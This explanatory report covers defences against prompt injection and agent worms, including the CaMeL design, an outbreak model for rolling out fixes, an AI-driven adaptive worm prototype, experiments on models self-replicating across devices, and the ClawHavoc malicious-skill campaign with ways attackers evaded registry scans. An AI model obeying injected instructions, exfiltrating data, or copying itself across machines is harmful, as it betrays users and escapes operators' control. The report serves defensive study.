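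Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to handle this week's invoices. The privileged model might write this plan before the agent opens any mail:

1. Fetch the new invoices.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the supplier, amount and order number in each.
3. Compare these with the company's orders.
4. If they match, ask an employee to approve payment to the account on file. Otherwise, flag the invoice.

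The malicious invoice can affect what the quarantined model returns in step 2, but it cannot make the agent forward contracts, because the plan has no step for that and the privileged model never reads the invoice. CaMeL sets the possible actions before the agent reads outside text, whereas Zha and Wang's RTW-A restricts the agent afterwards.

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that every action must belong to a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may decide which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. This holds however an attack is worded, so Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

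False data can still do harm within a valid plan. If step 4 paid whichever account the invoice named, an attacker could write in a different account number. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a separate policy, such as one that allows payments only to accounts on file. Someone has to write such a policy for each kind of action.

Agents also complete fewer tasks under this design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. This is partly because the privileged model has to write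 code to handle results it never sees, so developers must document the exact format that each tool returns.

A group of agents can still be compromised when each one is protected separately. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator had the records summarised, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three used the CaMeL defence. An injection in the database carried over into the summary, which the coordinator included in its instruction to the third agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

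Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner cannot see. The software rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by 3.2 points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The attack tests used only the benchmark's fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence, so the argument that outside text never reaches a planner is stronger evidence for the design than the test results.

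CaMeL fits less well when an agent works by looking at a screen, because such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out its responses to every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. An attacker could still mislead them with a false cookie notice inside an advertisement, because the plan already included a step for dismissing such notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It is hard to write a policy against it because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

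### Choosing where to put the fix

A sensible rule is to remove the capability if the task doesn't need it, isolate the outside data if it does, and rely on training only where the agent has to use judgement.

An agent that summarises the morning's mail does not need to send any. Without a sending tool, it can still write summaries, but the malicious invoice, however it is worded, can't get it to send contracts with that tool. OpenAI's removal of Artifactory from its research environment followed the same logic. An agent that pays invoices has to read outside text and make payments, so removing either ability would defeat its purpose. Its steps are predictable, though, so a fixed plan with payments restricted to known accounts suits it well.

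Other tasks can't be planned in advance because the outside text legitimately determines what to do. An employee might ask the agent to complete a new supplier's registration by following the supplier's instructions. The agent then has to judge which instructions belong to registration and which don't, such as a request for other suppliers' prices. For these tasks, the operator needs the most resistant model available, and should still cap what the agent can spend and require approval before it sends out anything confidential.

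The times in this comparison are rough estimates, since none of the studies measured them.

| Fix | Time to deploy | Variants covered | Lost usefulness | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes to days | All that depend on it | Any task that needs it | Operator |
| Require confirmation | Hours to days | Any wording, if the person notices | Delays and interruptions | Operator or product developer |
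| Restrict outbound connections | Hours to days | All that use a blocked route | Legitimate destinations not yet approved | Operator or product developer |
| Separate plan from data | Weeks or longer | All that need a new action, but not false data | 13 to 22 points of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench | Agent developer |
| Retrain the model | Usually the next model release | Many, with no guarantee | Little, in OpenAI's tests | Model provider |

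Operators who use an open-weight model can retrain it themselves, and others can train a separate filter, as in the Rapid Response study. Most customers of a commercial model have to wait for the provider to fix it, though the fix can reach all of them at once. The purchasing company should therefore restrict outgoing mail on the day it discovers the leak, and send the invoice to the provider as a training example. The company should keep the restriction when a more resistant model arrives, because without it a successful injection could leak the contracts again.

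## How fast, and to how many agents, must a fix spread?

The purchasing company can restrict its own outgoing mail, but if the malicious invoice is a worm, it can still spread among other companies' agents and come back. Epidemiologists use a simple model to estimate how many people must be vaccinated to end an outbreak, and it applies fairly well to agents. In this model, a fix can end an outbreak without reaching every agent. The number it must reach depends heavily on how quickly operators clean the infected ones.

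### The outbreak model

The infection rate, β, is the number of agents one infected agent infects per hour when all the others are vulnerable. If an infected agent emails three others an hour and one in five obeys the hidden instruction, β is 0.6. The cleaning rate, γ, is the share of infected agents that operators clean each hour. If agents stay infected for ten hours on average, γ is 0.1.

Let i be the share of agents infected at a given moment. Together they attempt infections at a rate of βi, but only the attempts that land on uninfected agents add to the total, and those are a share 1 − i of them. Cleaning removes γi. So:

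change in i per hour = βi(1 − i) − γi

At the start i is tiny, and the right-hand side is close to (β − γ)i. The outbreak therefore grows if β is larger than γ. The same condition can be written with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects when none is protected. An agent infects β others an hour for 1/γ hours, which gives:

R = β/γ

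The outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Now suppose that a share v of agents has a fix, and that the fix blocks a share e of the attempts against them. An attempt meets a protected agent with probability v and then fails with probability e, so the fix stops a share ev of all attempts. The reproduction number falls to R(1 − ev). Setting this below 1 and rearranging gives the share of agents that need the fix:

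v > (1 − 1/R)/e

With β at 0.6 and cleaning after ten hours, R is 6, and even a perfect fix must reach 83% of agents to end the outbreak. A fix that blocks 80% of attempts would have to reach 104% of agents, so it cannot end the outbreak alone. Even if every agent had it, R would still be 1.2. Cleaning after two hours, with no fix at all, also brings R down to 1.2. Combined with two-hour cleaning, the 80% fix needs to reach only 21% of agents.

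| Average time to cleaning | R | Share needing a perfect fix | Share needing a fix that blocks 80% | Share needing a fix that blocks 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 | 83% | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |
| 5 hours | 3 | 67% | 83% | Not enough alone |
| 2.5 hours | 1.5 | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1.2 | 17% | 21% | 33% |
| 1.5 hours | 0.9 | None | None | None |

When cleaning is incomplete, more agents need the fix. If operators clean agents after two hours but leave behind a carrier, such as an altered start-up file, in 30% of cases, the effective cleaning rate drops from 0.5 to 0.35 per hour. R then rises to 1.7, and the share of agents needing the 80% fix goes from 21% to 52%.

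### The deadline

The formula gives the number of agents that need the fix, but not how soon they need it. While few agents are infected, the outbreak grows at a rate of β − γ. If cleaning takes ten hours, the number of infected agents doubles about every 83 minutes, and in a population of 10,000 agents, one infection becomes 1,000 in about 14 hours. If cleaning takes two hours, the number doubles about every seven hours, and reaching 1,000 takes more than three days.

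Even a perfect fix can allow a large outbreak if it spreads slowly. Suppose that in the ten-hour case, a perfect fix is ready six hours after the first infection, when about 20 agents are infected. If it reaches another 10% of the 10,000 agents every hour, coverage passes 83% after a little over eight hours, and the outbreak peaks at about 160 infected agents. If it reaches only 5% an hour, the peak is about 1,000. Each hour of delay before the rollout starts multiplies the peak by about 1.6, as long as most agents are still uninfected.

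Delay also hurts because an outbreak can outgrow the staff available to clean infected agents. Suppose half the agents have the 80% fix and operators aim to clean infected ones after two hours. R is then 0.72, so the outbreak should shrink. But if the staff can clean at most 50 agents an hour, this holds only while the outbreak is small. With 100 agents infected, there are 36 new infections an hour and the staff can keep up. With 200 infected, there are 72 new infections an hour, which is more than the staff can clean, so a plan that would have ended the outbreak earlier no longer stops it from growing.

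### Assumptions, and very busy agents

The model assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact every other, that the rates and the attack stay the same, and that operators can find infected agents. If the attacker finds a wording that gets past the fix more often, e falls and a larger share of agents needs the fix. An outbreak that starts with one agent can also die out by chance, even when R is above 1.

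The formula covers only attacks that spread from agent to agent. Reducing R below 1 does not protect agents without the fix from an attacker who emails them all directly, so each of them needs it.

The assumption of equal contact is probably the least realistic. A help-desk agent or a coordinator may exchange far more messages than an agent with one user. Such an agent is more likely to catch the infection and passes it to more agents, so its effect grows with the square of its activity. Correcting for this means multiplying R by the average of the squared activity levels divided by the square of the average level.

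Suppose 1% of agents send and receive 50 times as many messages as the rest, while total traffic stays the same as in the two-hour example. The multiplier is 11.7, so R rises from 1.2 to 14. If operators installed a perfect fix on agents at random, they would have to reach 93% of them. If they installed it on only the busiest 1%, R would fall to about 0.5 and the outbreak would shrink. If the fix on those agents blocked only 80% of attempts, R would be 3.2 and the outbreak would still grow. Busy agents should therefore get the fix first, and it should work however the attack is worded, as human approval for bulk messages does.

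### Outbreaks among simulated agents

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated outbreaks in towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o. The agents talked in random pairs, and one of them began with an instruction to pass the attack on. In the town of 10, all the agents were infected after 4.7 turns on average. In the town of 50 it took about 11 turns, a little more than twice as long. The number infected rose almost exponentially at first and then levelled off as uninfected agents ran out, much as the equation predicts.

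The outcome depended on which memories the agents retrieved. Before speaking, each agent retrieved three, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. The attack text was written to get a high rating. When Lee and Tiwari removed this manipulation, agents stopped retrieving the attack and the number infected soon fell to zero. This had the same effect as a high cleaning rate, even though nobody had cleaned anything.

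In a separate test with agents working in sequence, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but it copied the text more accurately when it did obey, and it was easier to infect overall. Both models are old, and recent ones obey such text much less often. This lowers β, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of an outbreak than for its speed today.

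In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated far more agents, up to a million, which shared images as they talked. An altered image placed in one agent's memory spread to nearly all of them in about 30 rounds of conversation. They derived a similar threshold, below which recovery outpaces infection and the outbreak dies out, but left open how to build a defence that brings an outbreak below it.

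*Cowpox* (2025) proposed a cure that spreads in the same way as the attack. A few agents produce a harmless image designed to rank above the infectious one when an agent searches its memory. Other agents then retrieve and share the cure instead. Cleaning capacity grows as the cure spreads, which gets around the limit on staff. However, the cure works only while it outranks the attack, and an attacker who knew about it could try to produce an image that ranks higher. The approach also requires agents to accept unrequested content from each other, which defences such as RTW-A are designed to prevent.

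### Worms whose patches came first

Past outbreaks of ordinary computer worms are better evidence of how fixes spread in practice. In January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked servers running Microsoft's database software, six months after Microsoft released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that more than 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes.

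At that initial speed, each infected server would have infected nearly 300 others even if cleaning it took only an hour on average. Stopping the spread would have required patching about 99.7% of vulnerable servers. Restarting a server removed Slammer, because the worm existed only in working memory, but an unpatched server could be reinfected almost immediately. Nobody could have distributed a fix in ten minutes, so only patches that operators had already installed helped.

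The WannaCry worm of May 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. An accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*). Each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it received an answer. When a security researcher registered the address, copies that could reach it stopped spreading, even on unpatched machines. This fix worked unusually fast because operators didn't have to install anything.

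### A worm that changes its attack for each machine

Slammer and WannaCry used fixed methods of attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a prototype worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that devises a new attack for each machine. An open-weight language model that fits on a single graphics processor looks for weaknesses, plans the attack and copies the worm to the new machine. Infected machines without a suitable processor send their model queries to infected machines that have one. Unlike the worms that spread through prompts, this worm takes over the computers themselves, including any that run a company's agents.

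The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, made up of Linux and Windows systems and simulated internet-connected devices. They ran the test 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8% of the network). It took about five days to reach half of the machines because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

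The worm's individual attacks often failed. It identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty attack code. In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates of the stages to estimate that a full attack works about 37% of the time. The worm made up for this by trying again from other infected machines. If the attempts were independent, four of them would produce at least one success 84% of the time.

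Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. By reading public advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers say it could start using a newly published flaw within hours. Because the worm could attack using the same advisories that operators need for patching, a fix would have very little time to spread after publication.

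The test network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The main runs also used a shared pool of graphics processors, so the researchers warn that the worm may have spread faster than it would have from a single capable machine. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

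The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential as in the outbreak model. One likely reason is that the network was small, so infected machines soon had few targets left. Nobody cleaned machines during the runs, so the results do not give a reproduction number for a defended network.

### Does patching one flaw still stop a worm?

Operators could stop earlier worms by patching the specific flaws they used, but the researchers argue that patching one flaw doesn't stop this worm, because it looks for another way in. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, adds in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that some weaknesses, such as a reused password or a badly configured database, aren't software bugs and have no patch. In the outbreak model, a patch for one flaw blocks nearly every attempt by a worm that depends on that flaw, but only a small share of attempts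 by a worm with many alternatives.

That argument seems right, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no one patched anything during a run. Patching can still help, because the prototype does not discover unknown flaws. It uses published ones, misconfigurations and stolen passwords, so a machine without these would give it nothing to exploit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists patching among the measures that break the worm's paths, along with dividing the network, isolating machines and revoking credentials.

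Some of those measures work regardless of the flaw. If a network is divided so that each machine can reach only three others, a worm on one machine can directly infect at most three more. The researchers say in an accompanying Q&A that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm. They also did not try to conceal the prototype, which contacted its other copies through unusual network ports and reused stolen credentials across machines. A monitoring system could catch both. A worm built by criminals would probably hide better, but five days still gives defenders much more time than Slammer did.

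Outside opinion is divided on how much such laboratory results mean. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, described test environments as "like soft jelly" and expected an attacker to do worse in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly was discussing a different study of self-replication, by Palisade Research, but the objection applies equally to a network with no defences. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, calls the worm a "wake-up call" in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). Lie gave the researchers feedback on their paper, so this view is not fully detached. Lie adds that defenders can use the same technology to find and repair weaknesses first.

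O'Reilly's objection is a good reason to distrust the 61.8% figure as a forecast for a real company, but it is weaker against the basic finding that a small, freely available model can vary its attacks and keep spreading. Operators should still patch each known flaw quickly, but they should no longer expect one patch to end an outbreak.

### Slow worms on neglected devices

A worm can be hard to stop even if it spreads slowly. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. It concludes that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. A model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

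Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the separate steps of self-replication, but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that some security measures were removed for the tests, so success on real devices could take longer than projected.

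Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. But owners rarely check whether a TV box is infected, and that affects R more than the speed of spread does. Suppose the number doubles every three days and a device stays infected for a year on average before its owner cleans or replaces it. R is then about 85, and a perfect fix would have to reach nearly 99% of devices. In the earlier office example, the number of infected agents doubles in 83 minutes, yet R is only 6 because someone cleans them within hours.

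There would also be no central service to switch off, because the devices would run the model themselves. Papernot says that human attackers seldom had time for neglected computers, such as an old laptop in a basement, but that a worm could use them as a base for attacking something more valuable. A company that patches its own systems promptly could still face repeated attacks from devices it doesn't own and cannot clean.

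### What a large worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya's designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine.

Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to another worm like WannaCry or NotPetya is developing what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that spreads without any user action and gives the attacker extensive control. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits behind both worms, which appeared within two months of the exploits being leaked publicly. Halstead and Righetti therefore asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters what would happen if AI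 enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit with three months of full-time work.

Their risk model puts the extra expected damage from the first major worm at roughly $1–10 billion a year. The respondents' median estimate of total annual damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and their median probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled. These figures are rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how quickly AI was improving at exploit development. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

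The estimates also leave out much of the danger from an adaptive worm. The Toronto prototype spread over days by combining ordinary weaknesses, and needed no elite exploit. Such a worm might do less damage in its first hours than NotPetya did, but it could infect machines patched against any one exploit.

The survey also asked about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before its public release, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Slammer and WannaCry give some support to those doubts, because their victims had not installed patches that had been available for about six months and two months respectively. Finding flaws early helps only if the fixes reach enough machines before an attack.

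## What can registries, frameworks and model providers fix for everyone at once?

The victims of Slammer and WannaCry each had to install a patch themselves. Many agents depend on a few shared suppliers, some of which can apply a fix without waiting for anyone to install it. A registry can stop offering a malicious skill. Framework developers can ship a patch or choose safer default settings. A model provider can retrain its model, adjust the filters around it or close an attacker's account.

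How quickly such a fix protects people depends on where the faulty part runs. A registry controls its own servers, but not the copies users already downloaded. If a framework runs on users' computers, its developers may write a patch in a day and then wait months for users to install it. OpenClaw and its public skill registry, ClawHub, faced both limits in the same week of January 2026.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

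At that time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an attacker therefore needed only the time to prepare a package for each attempt. The registry did not verify identities, so it could not distinguish attackers from legitimate newcomers.

The first malicious skills appeared on 27 January, and mass uploads began on 31 January. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube summarisers, and their documentation claimed that the user first had to install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill that no antivirus engine flagged, because the package contained almost no code and the harmful part was the setup instructions.

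Counts of the malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184, mainly because they cover different dates and count different things. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), which named the campaign, reported an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from this campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counted uploads instead, reporting 28 between 27 and 29 January and 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The total of 414 may count a few skills twice, because the 386 include skills from accounts active in the first wave.

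The highest figure, 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. The company searched the registry's history up to 5 February, including packages that ClawHub had already removed, and may also have counted several packages for the same skill. It attributes 677 packages to the busiest account, whereas OpenSourceMalware found 354 skills from the same account. Koi kept scanning as the registry grew, and by 16 February its count had reached 824 out of more than 10,700 skills.

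These totals all overstate how varied the attacks were. For example, the busiest account published 28 near-identical copies of one "auto-updater" skill. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a larger collection and traced 88% of them to two accounts. Most of the campaign was one attack repeated under many names, and a registry is best placed to stop that kind of repetition.

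### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub began by removing skills by hand. It also let users report skills, and hid any that three different users had reported. Removal alone did not keep malicious skills off the registry for long. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake command-line tool that ClawHub took down on 3 February. A renamed copy soon appeared on the registry and had nearly 100 installations.

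By 9 February, ClawHub was sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill's files in a standard way and computes a SHA-256 hash of the package, a fingerprint that changes if anything in it changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed a package with that hash, ClawHub uses the earlier verdict. Otherwise it uploads the package, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts to work out what they would do. ClawHub approves skills the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

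OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet". The hash catches only an identical package. Because the package includes information about the publisher, the same skill uploaded from a new account gets a new hash, and the language model has to detect the attack again. Daily rescans let ClawHub block a skill it approved the day before if VirusTotal has new information. They help less when a skill fetches its harmful content from a website, because the attacker can change the website without changing the package.

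### What got past the scans

Attackers found a way around the scans within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills, from two accounts, with no malicious code in them. Each skill told users to install a program from a convincing website, and the scans flagged none of them. Vercel, the company hosting the website, had taken it offline by 9 February. That one action cut off the malware for all 40 skills, including copies people had already installed, until the attackers set up another site.

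More evasive malicious skills appeared after the first wave. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) found that many of that wave's obvious samples were gone, but that a skill posing as a data-recovery tool had passed ClawHub's checks. The skill could fetch and run any code its author put on a remote server. The server was no longer reachable, and the script's name, poc.py, suggests that the skill may have been a proof of concept. *MalSkills* (2026) gives stronger evidence that registry checks miss real threats. It found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that said they checked their skills.

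Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in June 2026 on five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One was clearly built to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. Its README began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Another security firm had disclosed this skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it.

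Two of the others are more discouraging because they were barely disguised. They reused the ClawHavoc lure almost unchanged, with a new server and different malware. ClawHub's automated audit still passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The last two were financial schemes that a malware scanner would be unlikely to recognise. One steered users to financial products through affiliate links that its publisher could change at any time, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet.

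OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and ClawHub announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help to screen skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of how often the scans fail than five skills among tens of thousands can. Two reviewers judged 180 skills drawn from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' results. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal caught 25%, and a scanner that matches known patterns caught 22%. The reviewers flagged privacy and financial concerns as well as malware, so the scanners may do better on malware alone.

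User reports are unlikely to fill this gap. In June, 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills had no stars or comments, so many harmful skills might never receive three reports.

| Step | Recurrence it stops | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a skill and ban its publisher | Repeats from that listing | Upload a renamed copy from another account |
| Match hashes | Repeats of an identical package | Change any file |
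| Read the package with a language model | Some variants | Move the malware to a website, or pad a file |
| Rescan daily | Repeats of a skill that passed at first | Change only the content on an outside server |
| Take down the malware's website | Repeats through every skill that links to it | Set up a new server |

The clean-up of known malicious skills seems to have worked eventually. When Zhao and colleagues checked the registry on 15 July, they could identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. The check does not show how long the removals took. OpenSourceMalware had reported in February that the busiest account was already gone, so the April collection probably included archived files.

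### Blocking a skill does not remove it

None of the steps in the table prevents re-entry, because they all leave the user's computer as it was. OpenClaw lists "held, quarantined, revoked, or hidden" as states in which a skill is not fully available for public installation. These labels protect people who haven't installed the skill yet, but they don't delete copies that are already installed.

It is hard to know how many people that is. When Antiy CERT checked in early February, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available and had 14,285 downloads between them. But not everyone who downloads a skill follows its setup instructions, and according to Tencent, the security firm Silverfort showed in March that anyone could inflate the download counter.

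Copies can also survive elsewhere in the distribution system. ClawHub's official GitHub repository, a backup of the registry, kept skills that ClawHub had removed, so people who copied the whole repository received malware that the registry no longer offered. The repository was inaccessible by June, which closed that source but also deprived researchers of evidence. The programming language Go has a similar problem because its package service keeps its own copies of published code. After the findings in *Beyond Takedown* (2026) were reported, GitHub removed 684 malicious repositories, and Google's Go team had to deal separately with 1,377 malicious package versions.

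The closest thing to a recall on ClawHub was Clawdex, an outside tool from Koi that compares a user's installed skills with a list of known malicious ones. It can find copies that ClawHub cannot reach, but only if the user installs Clawdex, and Koi later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills. It would be more reliable for the framework to check a list of withdrawn skills whenever it starts and refuse to load any skill on the list. This would also cover careless users, provided their version of the framework included the check, but one wrong entry could disable a legitimate skill everywhere.

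Deleting the skill may not end the compromise. Unit 42 reports that some of the fake auto-updaters set up scheduled jobs that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. OX Security found that deleting keys in OpenClaw's web interface can leave the data behind. A useful recall notice would therefore tell users to uninstall the skill, clean the machine and replace their credentials.

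### Eleven days after a patch

A flaw in the OpenClaw framework, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, let attackers steal the token that controls an agent if its user visited a malicious web page. They could then switch off the agent's confirmation prompts and run commands on the user's computer. Admin By Request, a security vendor, says the flaw affected even agents that accepted connections only from the user's own machine, because the user's browser made the connection. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 29 January, less than 24 hours after receiving the report.

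Users were much slower to install the patch. SecurityScorecard, a security company, scanned the internet for exposed OpenClaw control panels and found them at 28,663 internet addresses, with 12,812 instances open to remote takeover. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these results on 9 February, 11 days after the patch. According to HEAL Security, 78% of exposed instances were still running older versions that carried the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so at most 22% had installed the fix.

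SecurityScorecard also classed 63% of deployments as vulnerable, but 12,812 is 45% of 28,663 and 32% of the 40,214 separate instances given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The figures evidently use different definitions. The share of deployments running old versions is the most direct measure of how many people had updated.

If the same fraction of the remaining users kept installing the patch each day, coverage would take about 11 weeks to reach 83%, the share needed to end the outbreak in the earlier example where cleaning took ten hours. This estimate is rough because people who leave a control panel open to the internet may be less careful than other users, and the scan covered only exposed agents.

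Safer defaults can protect people who never change a setting, but it is unclear how much they would have helped here. SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet unless the user restricted it, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* says the default was local access only. If Censys is right, many owners exposed their agents on purpose, and a new default would not have stopped them. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the 17,470 instances it identified ran on cloud or hosting services, which suggests that owners deliberately installed them on servers. This hosting pattern also means a few hosting companies could have warned most of the owners.

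*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May, or nearly six a day. Few owners could read that many, let alone decide which were urgent. Automatic updates are the only realistic way to keep most self-hosted agents up to date, though they would spread a faulty update as quickly as a fix.

### Hosted services and downloaded copies

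OpenClaw's disclosure policy treats software that it runs differently from software that its users run. ClawHub is a hosted service, so its staff can fix a flaw there for everyone. By default, OpenClaw publishes such flaws only if they have affected users or users need to act. It does publish flaws in software that people install, because they have to update it themselves. Attackers can read those notices too, as the Toronto worm did, so owners of self-hosted agents have to update before an attacker exploits the flaw, which users of a hosted service mostly don't have to worry about.

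Providers of hosted agents and models can update defences for all their users at once. When OpenAI restricted the links ChatGPT could open, or released a retrained version of Atlas, users did not have to find and apply a patch. Providers can also suspend accounts that are sending attacks. However, customers depend on the provider to act promptly and may not be told what changed.

The developer of a downloadable model can publish a more resistant version but cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have. Removing the model from a registry leaves those copies in place, just as removing a skill from ClawHub does. The Toronto worm ran its own model, so no provider could have stopped it by closing an account. Running a model without relying on a provider can also help defenders, as it helped Hugging Face's investigators.

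Many agents combine the two. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a commercial model gets the provider's latest training against prompt injection, even if the framework is months out of date. That training doesn't stop CVE-2026-25253, because the attack steals the token through the browser without needing to deceive the model. A fully patched framework with an old local model blocks that attack but lacks the latest training against prompt injection. The owner therefore needs to know who updates each part, and to take charge of any part that isn't updated automatically.

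Some weaknesses need fixes in both the registry and the framework. Agents sometimes invent the name of a skill, and an attacker can register that name and wait for agents to install it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) quotes ClawHub's reply to a report of this problem in May. ClawHub was considering reserving the riskiest names and making OpenClaw look up and verify a skill before installing it. Reserving a name would protect every ClawHub user immediately, but a change to OpenClaw's installation process would protect only those who updated.

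## How can organisations share what an attack taught them?

ClawHub could withdraw a malicious skill for everyone, but only after someone had noticed it. Suppliers rely on victims to report attacks. When no supplier can provide the fix, such as when an attack exploits a permission that many companies set too broadly, victims rely on each other for information. Sharing can fail even within one organisation, as it did with the message board at OpenAI. Sharing between organisations is harder, because a useful report often contains private data and may teach other attackers the method.

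### Five things a victim can pass on

The table lists five forms in which the company with the purchasing inbox could share what it knows about the malicious invoice. The forms in the lower rows are generally more reusable, and the lifetimes are rough estimates.

| Form | In the invoice case | When it goes stale | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of compromise | The sender's address and the invoice's file hash | Within hours or days, once the attacker changes them | Little about the method, though the address may belong to an innocent firm with a hijacked account |
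| Description of behaviour | An agent reads outside mail, then sends confidential files to a new recipient | After months or years, when attackers reach the goal another way | The general idea, and which systems the victim uses |
| Replayable test | A cleaned copy of the invoice, a mock mailbox and a check for success | When the model, tools or product change | A working attack |
| Security rule | Hold confidential documents addressed to unlisted recipients | When the company's work changes, or attackers find an exception | The company's limits and exceptions |
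| Patch | A product update that makes such mail wait for approval | When developers change the surrounding software | The flaw, to anyone who compares the old and new versions |

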